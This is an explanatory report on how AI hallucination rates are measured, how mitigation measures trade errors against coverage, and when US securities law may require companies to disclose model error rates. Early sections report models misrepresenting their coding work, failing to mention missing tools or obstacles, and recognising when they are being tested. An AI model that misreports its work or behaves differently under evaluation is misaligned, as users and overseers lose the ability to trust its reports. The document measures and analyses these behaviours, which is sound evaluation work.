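As models do more work on their own, more of their claims are about that work, such as that they ran the tests, searched the web or finished the job. When these claims are false, developers report them under "honesty" or "deception", so a reader who looks only at the hallucination results will miss them.

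The improvements on these tests are large. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary of its coding work in 4.6% of cases in one test, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally need a web search while the search tool was unavailable. At the highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

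OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its products, so the rates should be lower in normal use. The ratios are also hard to interpret without the rates. A tenfold improvement could take a model from 50% to 5%, where a customer would still have to check its work, or from 1% to 0.1%, where the customer could stop checking.

OpenAI found that its newest models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported their work (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this problem separately as "Blocker Deception". A report that omits an obstacle is confidently false output if it also presents an unfinished task as complete.

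### Audits of products in use

Independent auditors test the finished product, including any search tools and safeguards. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, shortly before the US midterm elections, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

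Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface rather than the public one. That objection is right in principle, but it is much weaker if, as the nonprofit said, the public website gave comparable results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. More generally, a company may have changed its product by the time an audit appears, so the audit's figure may no longer apply.

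The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The 45% includes missing and misleading attributions, which affected 31% of replies, so it is not an error rate, though it is often taken as one. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20%, which is much closer to a rate of confidently false output. The assistants in this study are now more than a year old, so the results are little evidence of how current products compare.

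*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial legal research tools, which search a database of real cases before they answer. The researchers wrote roughly 200 queries and graded the replies themselves. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%.

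Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the queries, but Lexis+ AI was more reliable. It answered 65% of the queries accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60%. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's replies were hallucinated, compared with more than 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's. The tests date from 2024 and the vendors have since updated their products, but the study is still a good model for an audit because people with legal training wrote the queries and read every reply.

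Court cases provide another kind of evidence. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US cases involving citations invented by AI by June 2026, compared with roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. These cases show that false output gets past professionals who have a duty to check it. The increase doesn't show whether models are getting worse, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in either year, and if that number grew more than eightfold, the rate of identified cases per filing fell.

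A low error rate per sentence can mean a much higher rate per document. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check notes that a language model had written from medical consultations. They found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences and judged 44% of those errors to be major, meaning that they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care if left uncorrected. The sentences came from 450 notes, so there was about one false sentence for every two or three notes. A hospital that read 1.47% as the share of notes with an error could greatly underestimate how much checking the notes need.

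### Why the numbers disagree

Test results disagree mostly because the tests differ in their questions, the total used to calculate the rate, whether the model can search, and the grader. The published figures for GPT-5 differ in all four ways. The SimpleQA figures for two 2025 versions of the model come from OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card. The figures for ChatGPT traffic are for the reasoning version.

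| Test of GPT-5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, October 2025 version | wrong answers, of all questions | 52% |
| SimpleQA, August 2025 version | wrong answers, of all questions | 49% |
| SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues' run | wrong answers, of all questions | 44% |
| KGHaluBench | requested facts that were wrong or missing | 24% |
| Vectara, newer articles | summaries with unsupported content | over 10% |
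| ChatGPT traffic, later comparison | responses with a major error | 7.3% |
| ChatGPT traffic, original chart | responses with a major error | 4.8% |
| ChatGPT traffic, original chart | incorrect claims | 4.5% |
| Vectara, older articles | summaries with unsupported content | 1.4% |
| ChatGPT traffic, later comparison | incorrect claims | 1.1% |

Differences in question difficulty probably account for most of the range. SimpleQA deliberately excludes easy questions, while people ask ChatGPT for many things that it handles easily. Results also depend on the subject. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a study that asked about scientific topics with a broad consensus and found that only 0.6% of the academic references ChatGPT gave were invented, far fewer than in earlier studies.

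Scores depend on a test's design even when the questions are easy. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a new Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model, which came from a rival company, scored 92.4%. If a model has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly, and its tries are independent, it has only about a 90% chance of being right ten times out of ten. A model that scores 92.4% could therefore get far fewer than 7.6% of its individual answers wrong.

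The choice of total matters most for models that know a lot and seldom abstain, such as GPT-5.4. It would hardly matter for a model that knows almost nothing and always guesses, because nearly every question would count toward every total.

Search access also differs between the SimpleQA runs, which allowed none, and OpenAI's original traffic test. Because the questions differ too, the table can't show how much of the gap is due to search.

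The grader's effect is harder to isolate because few testers publish enough detail. The best hint of its size is probably OpenAI's two sets of traffic figures for one model. If a change of grader caused the difference between them, that change affected the figures more than the whole improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 did.

Tests also change while keeping the same name. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave that model a score of 61 on the company's Intelligence Index. In November, the company reported it tied with a model that scored 57. The index was probably revised in between, so a reader comparing the two scores could mistake the revision for a decline in the model. Anyone who quotes a score should give its date and the version of the test.

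### Do benchmarks predict error in use?

The evidence is already fairly conclusive that benchmarks do not predict a product's actual error rate, though they might still rank products correctly. GPT-5 answered about half of SimpleQA's questions wrongly, while OpenAI found major errors in 5% to 7% of its reasoning version's replies to users. SimpleQA is not meant to estimate errors in everyday use, and a company that presented its score that way would overstate the rate by a factor of seven or more.

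Whether benchmarks rank models correctly is less clear. One reason they might is that a model's tendency to abstain seems to carry over from one closed-book test to another. The SimpleQA column below shows results from Kalai and colleagues, and the other column shows results from Robertson and colleagues.

| Share of questions on which the model abstained | SimpleQA | KGHaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 50% |
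| GPT-5 | 7% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4% | 9% |

The comparison covers only three models, but the two teams used different questions and graders, and the cautious model stands out in both tests. Abstention has a large effect on hallucination rates, so a buyer could reasonably expect a model that guesses on one closed-book test to guess on others. The pattern may not hold for a product that can search, because the model can look up answers instead of guessing or abstaining.

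OpenAI also reports that, in its experience, gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on the older versions of HealthBench have. That is a reason to prefer the newer test, but it links the test to other tests rather than to patients or doctors.

General rankings are a poor guide to how often a model makes factual errors. In September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score on its Intelligence Index, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors on flagged conversations. Both results can be true because the index mostly measures things other than factual accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the index, alongside tests of coding, science and office work.

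*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a more direct comparison, in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its index of benchmark results. This is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't guarantee good work, though work can fall short without containing anything false.

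The voting audit also counts against the benchmarks, but only slightly. In October, Claude had a much higher error rate than ChatGPT in the audit, while a Claude model led AA-Omniscience on accuracy in November. However, the audit used earlier Claude models, and knowing a lot of facts doesn't help much with this year's polling hours.

Users' complaints are even weaker evidence, but they can point to problems that a benchmark misses. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, contrasts GPT-6.2's high scores with developers' reports of instability, poor communication and more hallucination. One well-known entrepreneur called the model basically unusable eight minutes after its release, which is too soon to have measured an error rate. Still, the complaints about communication fit OpenAI's own finding that the GPT-6.2 models more often fail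 to mention obstacles.

Newer models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and argues that test results will therefore become more misleading. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Most of this evidence concerns safety tests. Recognising a test could make a model more careful about admitting ignorance or describing its own work, but it can't help the model recall a fact it never learned, such as a person's birthday.

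Only the large developers are in a position to test properly whether versions of a product with better benchmark scores make fewer errors in real conversations. For each of about ten versions, a developer would record the scores on several public benchmarks, draw a random sample of real conversations, and have people grade the replies without knowing which version produced them. It could then compare the scores with the error rates. OpenAI already has benchmark scores and traffic-based error rates for several generations of its models, so it could publish at least a rough version of this comparison now.

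## What mitigation measures remove and what they leave

Developers can reduce confidently false output by giving a model better information, making it abstain more often, or checking its replies before users see them. Most of these measures also remove some correct answers.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots risk, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of questions attempted. If a model abstains first on the questions it is most likely to get wrong, risk falls as coverage falls. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. Three of their prompts each give one point on the curve. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

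| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, per 1,000 questions | Right, per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 517 | 453 |
| Payoffs for answering and abstaining | 56.4% | 35.5% | 200 | 364 |
| Invitation to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 64 | 226 |

The second prompt produces 317 fewer wrong answers than the first and 89 fewer right ones, a trade-off most users would accept. Switching to the third prompt removes another 136 wrong answers but also 138 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Even at 29% coverage, more than a fifth of the answers are wrong.

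Strictly, these three points don't form a curve, because they come from three different prompts rather than one system with an adjustable threshold. When Zong and colleagues instead released only the answers in which the model stated the most confidence, 32.3% were wrong at the same 56.4% coverage as the middle point. The model can therefore do slightly better than the middle point shows.

A filter that withheld answers at random would produce a flat line, because it would reduce the number of wrong answers but not the share of the remaining answers that are wrong. The slope of the curve shows how well a system chooses which answers to withhold.

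### Search and retrieval

A system with search turns the question into a query and receives a list of results, each with a short snippet. The model may open some of the pages before it writes an answer from what it has read. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested this process on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as football transfers, company revenues and warnings on drug labels.

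GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, was asked whether claims about these facts were accurate. It was right in 192 of 345 attempts (55.7%) without search and 432 of 443 (97.5%) with search. Wrong verdicts fell from 153 to 11, although the model attempted 98 more claims with search.

Few safeguards have an effect this large, but the test favours search. Walters and colleagues chose facts that the model could not have learned in training, and they paired true claims with outdated ones, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. Search helps less when a model has already learned the answer.

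Even with search, Luna got 13 of 201 answers wrong when it had to supply the fact itself. One cause is that models often don't open the pages they find. Luna opened none in 53.6% of its searches. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, it ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. It said yes and cited PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

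Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six open-weight configurations (models whose weights anyone can download) identical search results. Answers based on snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. To check whether reading the page makes the difference, they tested 50 claims about athletes. Gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page, and never when the page was already in the prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors to 8 out of 49, so some models give the old answer even when the prompt contains the new one.

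Retrieval also lets a model misstate a source it has just found, an error that a model without retrieval can't make. In 2.6% of Luna's graded answers, the cited page contradicted the answer. Users could catch many of these errors by following the link. In the tests with identical results, 27 of 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer.

A citation is poor evidence that an answer is right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports on two products that answer from supplied documents, one from CustomGPT.ai and one built on Gemini. In tests of 3,000 questions each, they gave 64 and 70 wrong answers respectively, not counting questions planted to test gaps in the documents. The CustomGPT.ai product cited sources for 98% of its wrong answers, and the Gemini product for all of its wrong answers. Since the Gemini product cited sources in nearly every reply,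 the presence of a citation didn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The systems tested were not supposed to answer the planted questions, but they did so between 0% and 98% of the time, depending on how their makers had set them to handle limited evidence.

Searching in several rounds adds another risk. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a false statement from one round can reinforce itself by becoming the basis for the next search.

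### Training that rewards abstention

Developers can also penalize wrong answers during training. TruthRL, for example, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Alternatively, developers can leave the model unchanged and add a filter that withholds answers below a chosen level of confidence. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods when both answer the same share of questions, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

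They split the risk into parts:

r = r₀/c − G − D × (1 − c)/c.

- r₀ is the error rate when the original model answers everything, and c is the coverage.
- G is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of attempts.
- D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. A filter withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong, which leaves 160 errors in the 700 answers it still gives, or 22.9%. If training also corrects a net 35 of the remaining answers, the error rate falls to 125 in 700, or 17.9%.

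TruthRL left an average risk of 26.9% at an average coverage of about 56%. A filter that compares several sampled answers left a risk of 31.3% when applied to the untrained models. Both were equally good at choosing what to withhold, with D at about 84%, so roughly one abstention in six discarded a right answer. TruthRL had the lower risk because its answers were better. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models only for accuracy and then added a filter that uses the models' internal activity, the risk was 26.0%, slightly below TruthRL's.

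The filter also has a practical advantage, because developers can adjust its threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining, and coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. A developer that wants a more cautious version for hospitals may therefore not get it by changing the reward.

Terven and colleagues found clearer gains from selecting a model's answers than from retraining the model. They worked with one model, Qwen3-14B, and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. On 2,000 questions from the TriviaQA benchmark, the selector raised coverage (the share of questions answered) to 30.9%, from 20.2% with a simpler confidence filter, and lowered risk (the share of released answers that were wrong) from 23.0% to 14.5%. Their changes to reinforcement learning helped on average, but results varied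 too much across three training runs to establish a benefit.

Terven and colleagues trained and tuned the selector only on TriviaQA, and it did much worse on 500 questions from another benchmark, NQ-Open. It attempted only 9.5% of them, got 43% of those wrong, and scored below a system that always abstains. The strict grading overstates these error rates somewhat. When the researchers later checked 150 replies, they found that it had rejected 40 correct answers. Even so, a company can't assume that a filter tuned and tested on general-knowledge questions will work on its customers' tax questions.

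### Instructions that state a payoff

Changing the prompt is much cheaper than retraining. The I-CALM prompt asks the model how confident it is, sets out principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and announces payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays better than abstaining when

p − (1 − p) > 0.4,

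so when p is above 70%. A calibrated model that followed the payoffs would be wrong in at most 30% of its attempts. GPT-5 mini was wrong in 35.5%. The margin of error is about one percentage point, which implies a sample of more than 10,000 questions, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

Whenever a model abstained, Zong and colleagues made it give its best guess. This showed that GPT-5 mini had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. The same abstention prompt reduced the risk from 44.4% to 32.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 71% coverage, and from 68.3% to 51.5% for the older Llama 3 8B, at 45% coverage. Simply inviting Llama to say "I don't know" made it abstain on 99.8% of questions.

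Models don't seem to calculate with the payoffs they are given, though. In one trial, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. At the higher penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99.4% confident, yet the share of GPT-5 mini's attempts that were wrong hardly changed (41.8% and 42.5%). The model responded much more to the reward for abstaining. A company that tells its model that errors carry a heavy penalty still has to measure the instruction's effect.

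### Detectors and doubt signals

One family of detectors relies on the fact that a guessing model often gives different answers on different tries. The detector asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the semantic entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69. The system withholds the answer when the entropy is above a threshold. The cost is several extra replies per question, plus the work of comparing them.

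Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one in 75% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model. But Qwen3 4B answered many questions with zero entropy, and some of those answers were wrong. On biomedical questions, entropy-based methods could reduce the error rate among Ministral 8B's answers to 15% only if the model declined to answer nearly every question.

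Adding a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity lowered this floor. Training the classifier requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Larger models may behave differently, but large models also repeat errors. When Kalai and colleagues tried the two-answer safeguard, a simple relative of semantic entropy, on four leading models, it still let through wrong answers to between 9% and 20% of SimpleQA questions.

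A model can also check its own answer in a separate step. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares self-checking with simpler filters at fixed coverage, so the model answers the same share of questions under each method. When Qwen-7B answered 80% of a set of science questions, the error rate among its answers was 36.9% with a filter based on the average probability of the answer's tokens and 27.1% with self-checking. On a second benchmark, of questions that invite common misconceptions, self-checking lowered the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another simple probability score did better, at 37.5%.

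Most attempts to teach a model to express uncertainty require people to grade thousands of answers first. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, avoided this by scoring each of the model's answers by the average log-probability of its tokens. An answer whose two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores −0.51, while one with 0.95 for both scores −0.05. They trained each model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions whose answers scored lowest and to keep its original answers to the rest.

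The test covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and used 700 questions. The share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, with 38% of the questions answered. A version trained on marked answers reached 14.9%. The researchers detected no difference between the two methods for any of the models, but this doesn't prove the methods are equally good, since 38% of 700 questions is only about 266 answers. The smallest Qwen model answered 8% of the questions, or about 56, and 28.6% of those answers were wrong. The plausible range for that rate is 18% to 41%, which is too wide to support a general claim.

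Wrong answers with high scores remain. Asaria and colleagues report them on 36% of all questions. That figure can't be for Llama 3.1 8B at 38% coverage, because only about 6% of all questions get a wrong answer there. It presumably comes from a looser threshold or a weaker model.

### Layers that block or repair answers

Some systems put a separate layer between the model and the user. The one in Hintsanen's 50-question experiment combines three scores from 0 to 1: agreement between three sampled answers (A), stability when the question is reworded (P), and overlap between the words of the answer and the supplied text (C). It blocks the answer if

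1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55.

Hintsanen wrote the questions by hand and put them to three older OpenAI models.

| Share of questions answered when the model should have abstained or wrongly | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Blocking layer | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Instruction to abstain | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The instruction produced nearly all of the effect. Adding the blocking layer changed the result for only one question out of 50, with one model, so the experiment can't show that the layer helps in general. The combination also needs about 22 model calls per question, and with the two GPT-4o models it refused to answer one of the ten questions that had a clear answer.

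The layer did worst when two supplied documents disagreed, letting through 7 of 10 answers from each GPT-4o model. If a model always picks the same document, its answers look consistent and well supported. An answer with A at 0.67, P at 0.46 and C at 0.26, near the lowest values Hintsanen reports for such answers, scores 0.54 and passes.

The layer scored better on a second test, which used 100 questions with no supplied text. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 38 of them despite the instruction to abstain, and the layer blocked all 38 answers. But C is always zero in that test, which makes blocking much more likely, and a system that refused every question would also have had a perfect score.

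A layer can try to repair an answer instead of blocking all of it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) started with 2,700 answers based on supplied documents. People had marked 943 of them as containing unsupported statements. A detector flagged 916 answers, including 740 of the faulty ones. It missed the other 203 faulty answers, so even a perfect repair step would have left 7.5% of the 2,700 answers faulty.

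The system then split the flagged answers into single claims, compared each with the source, and deleted, replaced or rewrote those that seemed unsupported. Deletion removed the most errors but kept only 64.3% of the text, while rewriting kept 80.1% and left more errors. The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that people had marked as clean, partly because the checker was usually wrong when it called a claim unsupported. In the sample that Mulakkayala and colleagues could compare with human markings, only 40% of those judgments matched.

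The amount of error measured after deletion depended on which model graded the answers. Three language models graded the same 916 answers before and after deletion. The share with unsupported content fell by 39 percentage points according to one model's grades, 26 according to another's and 4 according to the third's. Deletion helped most by all three models' grades, but a company could choose among these figures to make the same safeguard look excellent or nearly useless. Deleting more text would further improve the score, whether or not the shorter answer was useful to the reader.

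### Human review

If a share e of answers is false and reviewers catch a share k of the false ones, the share that gets through is

e × (1 − k).

If 5% of a model's answers are false, reviewers who catch 90% of the false answers leave 0.5% of all answers false, while reviewers who catch 40% leave 3%. Companies that mention human review seldom know what share of false answers their reviewers catch, and experiments suggest that this share varies widely.

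*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment shows that experts can accept errors they would normally avoid, but its figures don't carry over directly to a language model in a clinic, because the suggestions were simulated and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate.

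The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer who can approve a reply with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it has the same incentive to let errors through.

Medical studies of real language models are more encouraging but harder to interpret. In the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses, and doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall. The researchers conclude that cardiologists usually identify the hallucinations. However, the 6.5% figure is based on what the cardiologists reported, so it excludes any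 hallucinations they all missed.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate how often physicians catch such errors. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* cites earlier studies in which physicians did not reliably find or correct transcription errors, and warns that reviewing large numbers of notes may cause fatigue.

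A company can measure k for its own reviewers by mixing known false answers into their normal work and counting how many they catch. The planted errors should resemble the ones the company's model makes, since obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are.

### Error before and after

A company could truthfully say that it "uses retrieval and human review" at almost any remaining error rate. If two companies started with false answers to 8% of their customers' questions, and one reduced the rate to 1% and the other to 7%, both could make that statement. An informative statement needs to give the error rates before and after the safeguards, measured on the same questions, and the share of questions the system answered.

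Suppose a company tests its product on 2,000 customer questions.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 1,900 (95%) | 1,700 (85%) |
| False answers | 160 | 60 |
| Right answers | 1,740 | 1,640 |
| False, of all questions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| False, of attempts | 8.4% | 3.5% |

The company could advertise that its safeguards remove more than 60% of false answers. The table also shows that they remove 100 correct answers and that about one answer in 28 is still false.

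Tests before and after adding a safeguard have to use the same questions, because easier questions in the second test would lower the error rate even if the safeguard did nothing. Using the same questions also reveals errors that the safeguard introduces, such as when the model relies on an outdated page for a question it would have answered correctly from memory. A net reduction of 100 false answers could consist of 110 removed and 10 added.

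Companies also can't calculate the combined effect of several safeguards by multiplying their separate miss rates. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors leave 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. Overlap is likely, because an error that a model repeats with high confidence can get past both a comparison of sampled answers and a check of token probabilities. If the error also reads well and comes with a citation, a tired reviewer may miss it too. The "after" figure should come from a test of the whole system, including the reviewers.

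## When the law requires a company to speak about model error

A company that knows its model's residual error rate may not have to publish it. Gunderson Dettmer's *‘AI-Washing’* (2025), a law firm's guide for public companies, notes that the SEC's disclosure requirements don't explicitly mention AI. Any duty to publish the rate must therefore come from general rules, which cover only material information and often apply only when something else obliges the company to speak.

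### Materiality

The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a shareholder vote. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Put another way, disclosing the fact would probably have significantly changed the "total mix" of information. The Court applied the same test to buying and selling shares in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988).

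The total mix includes what investors already know. Most of them know that language models make mistakes, so disclosing this adds very little. An error rate could add a lot, especially if it is much higher than investors assume or than a rival's. But Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion in *TSC* warned against burying shareholders in trivial information, and Atkins, in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, repeats the warning to argue that the current rules produce too much trivial disclosure.

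*Basic* also covers events that may never happen. Basic Inc. had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was. The Court said that whether such an event is material depends on how likely it is, balanced against how much it would affect the company. A 5% chance of ruin can therefore be material, but a large company can treat a near-certain cost of a few thousand dollars as immaterial.

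An error rate that a company has measured is a fact, but the consequences of the errors, such as injuries, lawsuits and lost customers, are still uncertain. Suppose two companies each find a confidently false statement in 1% of the documents their models write. One sells software that summarises hospital records, and hospital staff correct 95% of the faulty summaries. The other makes furniture and uses a chatbot to write up internal meetings.

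| | Medical summariser | Furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Documents a year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Documents with a false statement | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty documents that nobody corrects | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Assumed harm | one injury claim of $2 million per 1,000 uncorrected summaries | 20 minutes of wasted time per document, at $60 an hour |
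| Annual cost | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 5% | 0.01% |

The summariser also faces a less likely but much larger loss. If there is a 10% chance each year that a publicised injury will drive away a customer worth 30% of its revenue, a reasonable investor would surely want to know about that possible $60 million loss. The furniture maker's errors are certain but their cost is trivial, so the same 1% is almost certainly immaterial there.

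Courts don't decide materiality by adding up expected losses like this, and the SEC's staff has warned companies since 1999 against relying only on a fixed percentage, such as 5%. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a company had received reports that users of its cold remedy, which brought in about 70% of its sales, had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so couldn't be material. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, but added that the mere existence of such reports isn't enough to make them material. The summariser's maker therefore can't dismiss three serious injuries just because three is too few to establish a rate.

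The company's own behaviour is also evidence of materiality. According to Gunderson Dettmer, the SEC's staff treats discussion of AI in board meetings and on earnings calls as a sign that AI is material to the company. A company whose directors review the hallucination rate every quarter would struggle to argue that the rate doesn't matter to shareholders.

### Risk factors, known trends and registration statements

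Regulation S-K is the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing that are not financial statements. Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky, and to explain concisely how each one affects it. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and requires any that are listed to go at the end under the caption "General Risk Factors". A company that sells AI-generated summaries to hospitals would have to explain that false statements in them could injure patients and lead hospitals to end their contracts. Item 105 doesn't explicitly require the company to disclose how often its summaries contain false statements.

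Item 303, which covers management's discussion and analysis, requires managers to describe known trends or uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on revenue or income. If they can't tell whether a known uncertainty will materialise, the SEC's guidance is to assume that it will. They then have to disclose it unless they conclude that a material effect isn't reasonably likely.

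A steady 1% error rate that customers accept may not be a trend. But suppose the summariser's model supplier releases a new version, the rate rises to 3%, and two hospitals ask for refunds. Managers now know of a change that could well reduce revenue. They would have to describe it, and it would be hard to do so clearly without saying roughly how much the rate rose.

Both items apply to a registration statement for a first sale of shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes the company liable if that document misstates a material fact, omits one that the rules require, or omits one needed to keep the rest from misleading readers. Buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive or even carelessness. If they paid the offering price of $20 and the shares were worth $14 when they sued, they could claim up to $6 a share, or $300 million on 50 million shares. The company can reduce this by proving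 that something other than the misstatement or omission caused part of the fall.

Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements in 1995. It protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong, if meaningful warnings accompanied the forecast or if the investors can't prove that the company knew it was false. The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, so a company that writes "we expect to halve our hallucination rate next year" in its first prospectus has to rely on an older and less certain doctrine, under which courts read forecasts together with the warnings around them. The safe harbor also doesn't cover "our hallucination rate is 1%", even for an established public company, because that is a statement about the present.

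### Silence and half-truths

*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) concerned a company that didn't discuss an upcoming international rule in its public filings, though Item 303 arguably required it to. The rule would restrict the use of high-sulphur fuel oil in shipping, and a Macquarie subsidiary stored large amounts of that fuel. When Macquarie later announced that customers had cut back on storage, its shares fell by about 41%.

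The shareholders sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the main antifraud rule. A unanimous Supreme Court held that pure omissions don't violate it. An omission violates the rule only if it makes something the company said misleading. The Court compared such a half-truth to a child telling his parents that he had dessert when he had eaten a whole cake. Not telling them about the cake at all would be a pure omission.

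The distinction doesn't protect silence under every law.

| Provision | Who enforces it | Can silence alone violate it? | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5(b), any statement connected with buying or selling shares | investors and the SEC | no | intent or recklessness |
| Section 11, registration statements | investors who bought the shares | yes, if a rule required the fact | none, for the company |
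| Section 17(a)(2), offers and sales of securities | the SEC | no | negligence |
| Section 13(a), periodic and current reports | the SEC | yes, if a rule required the fact | none |

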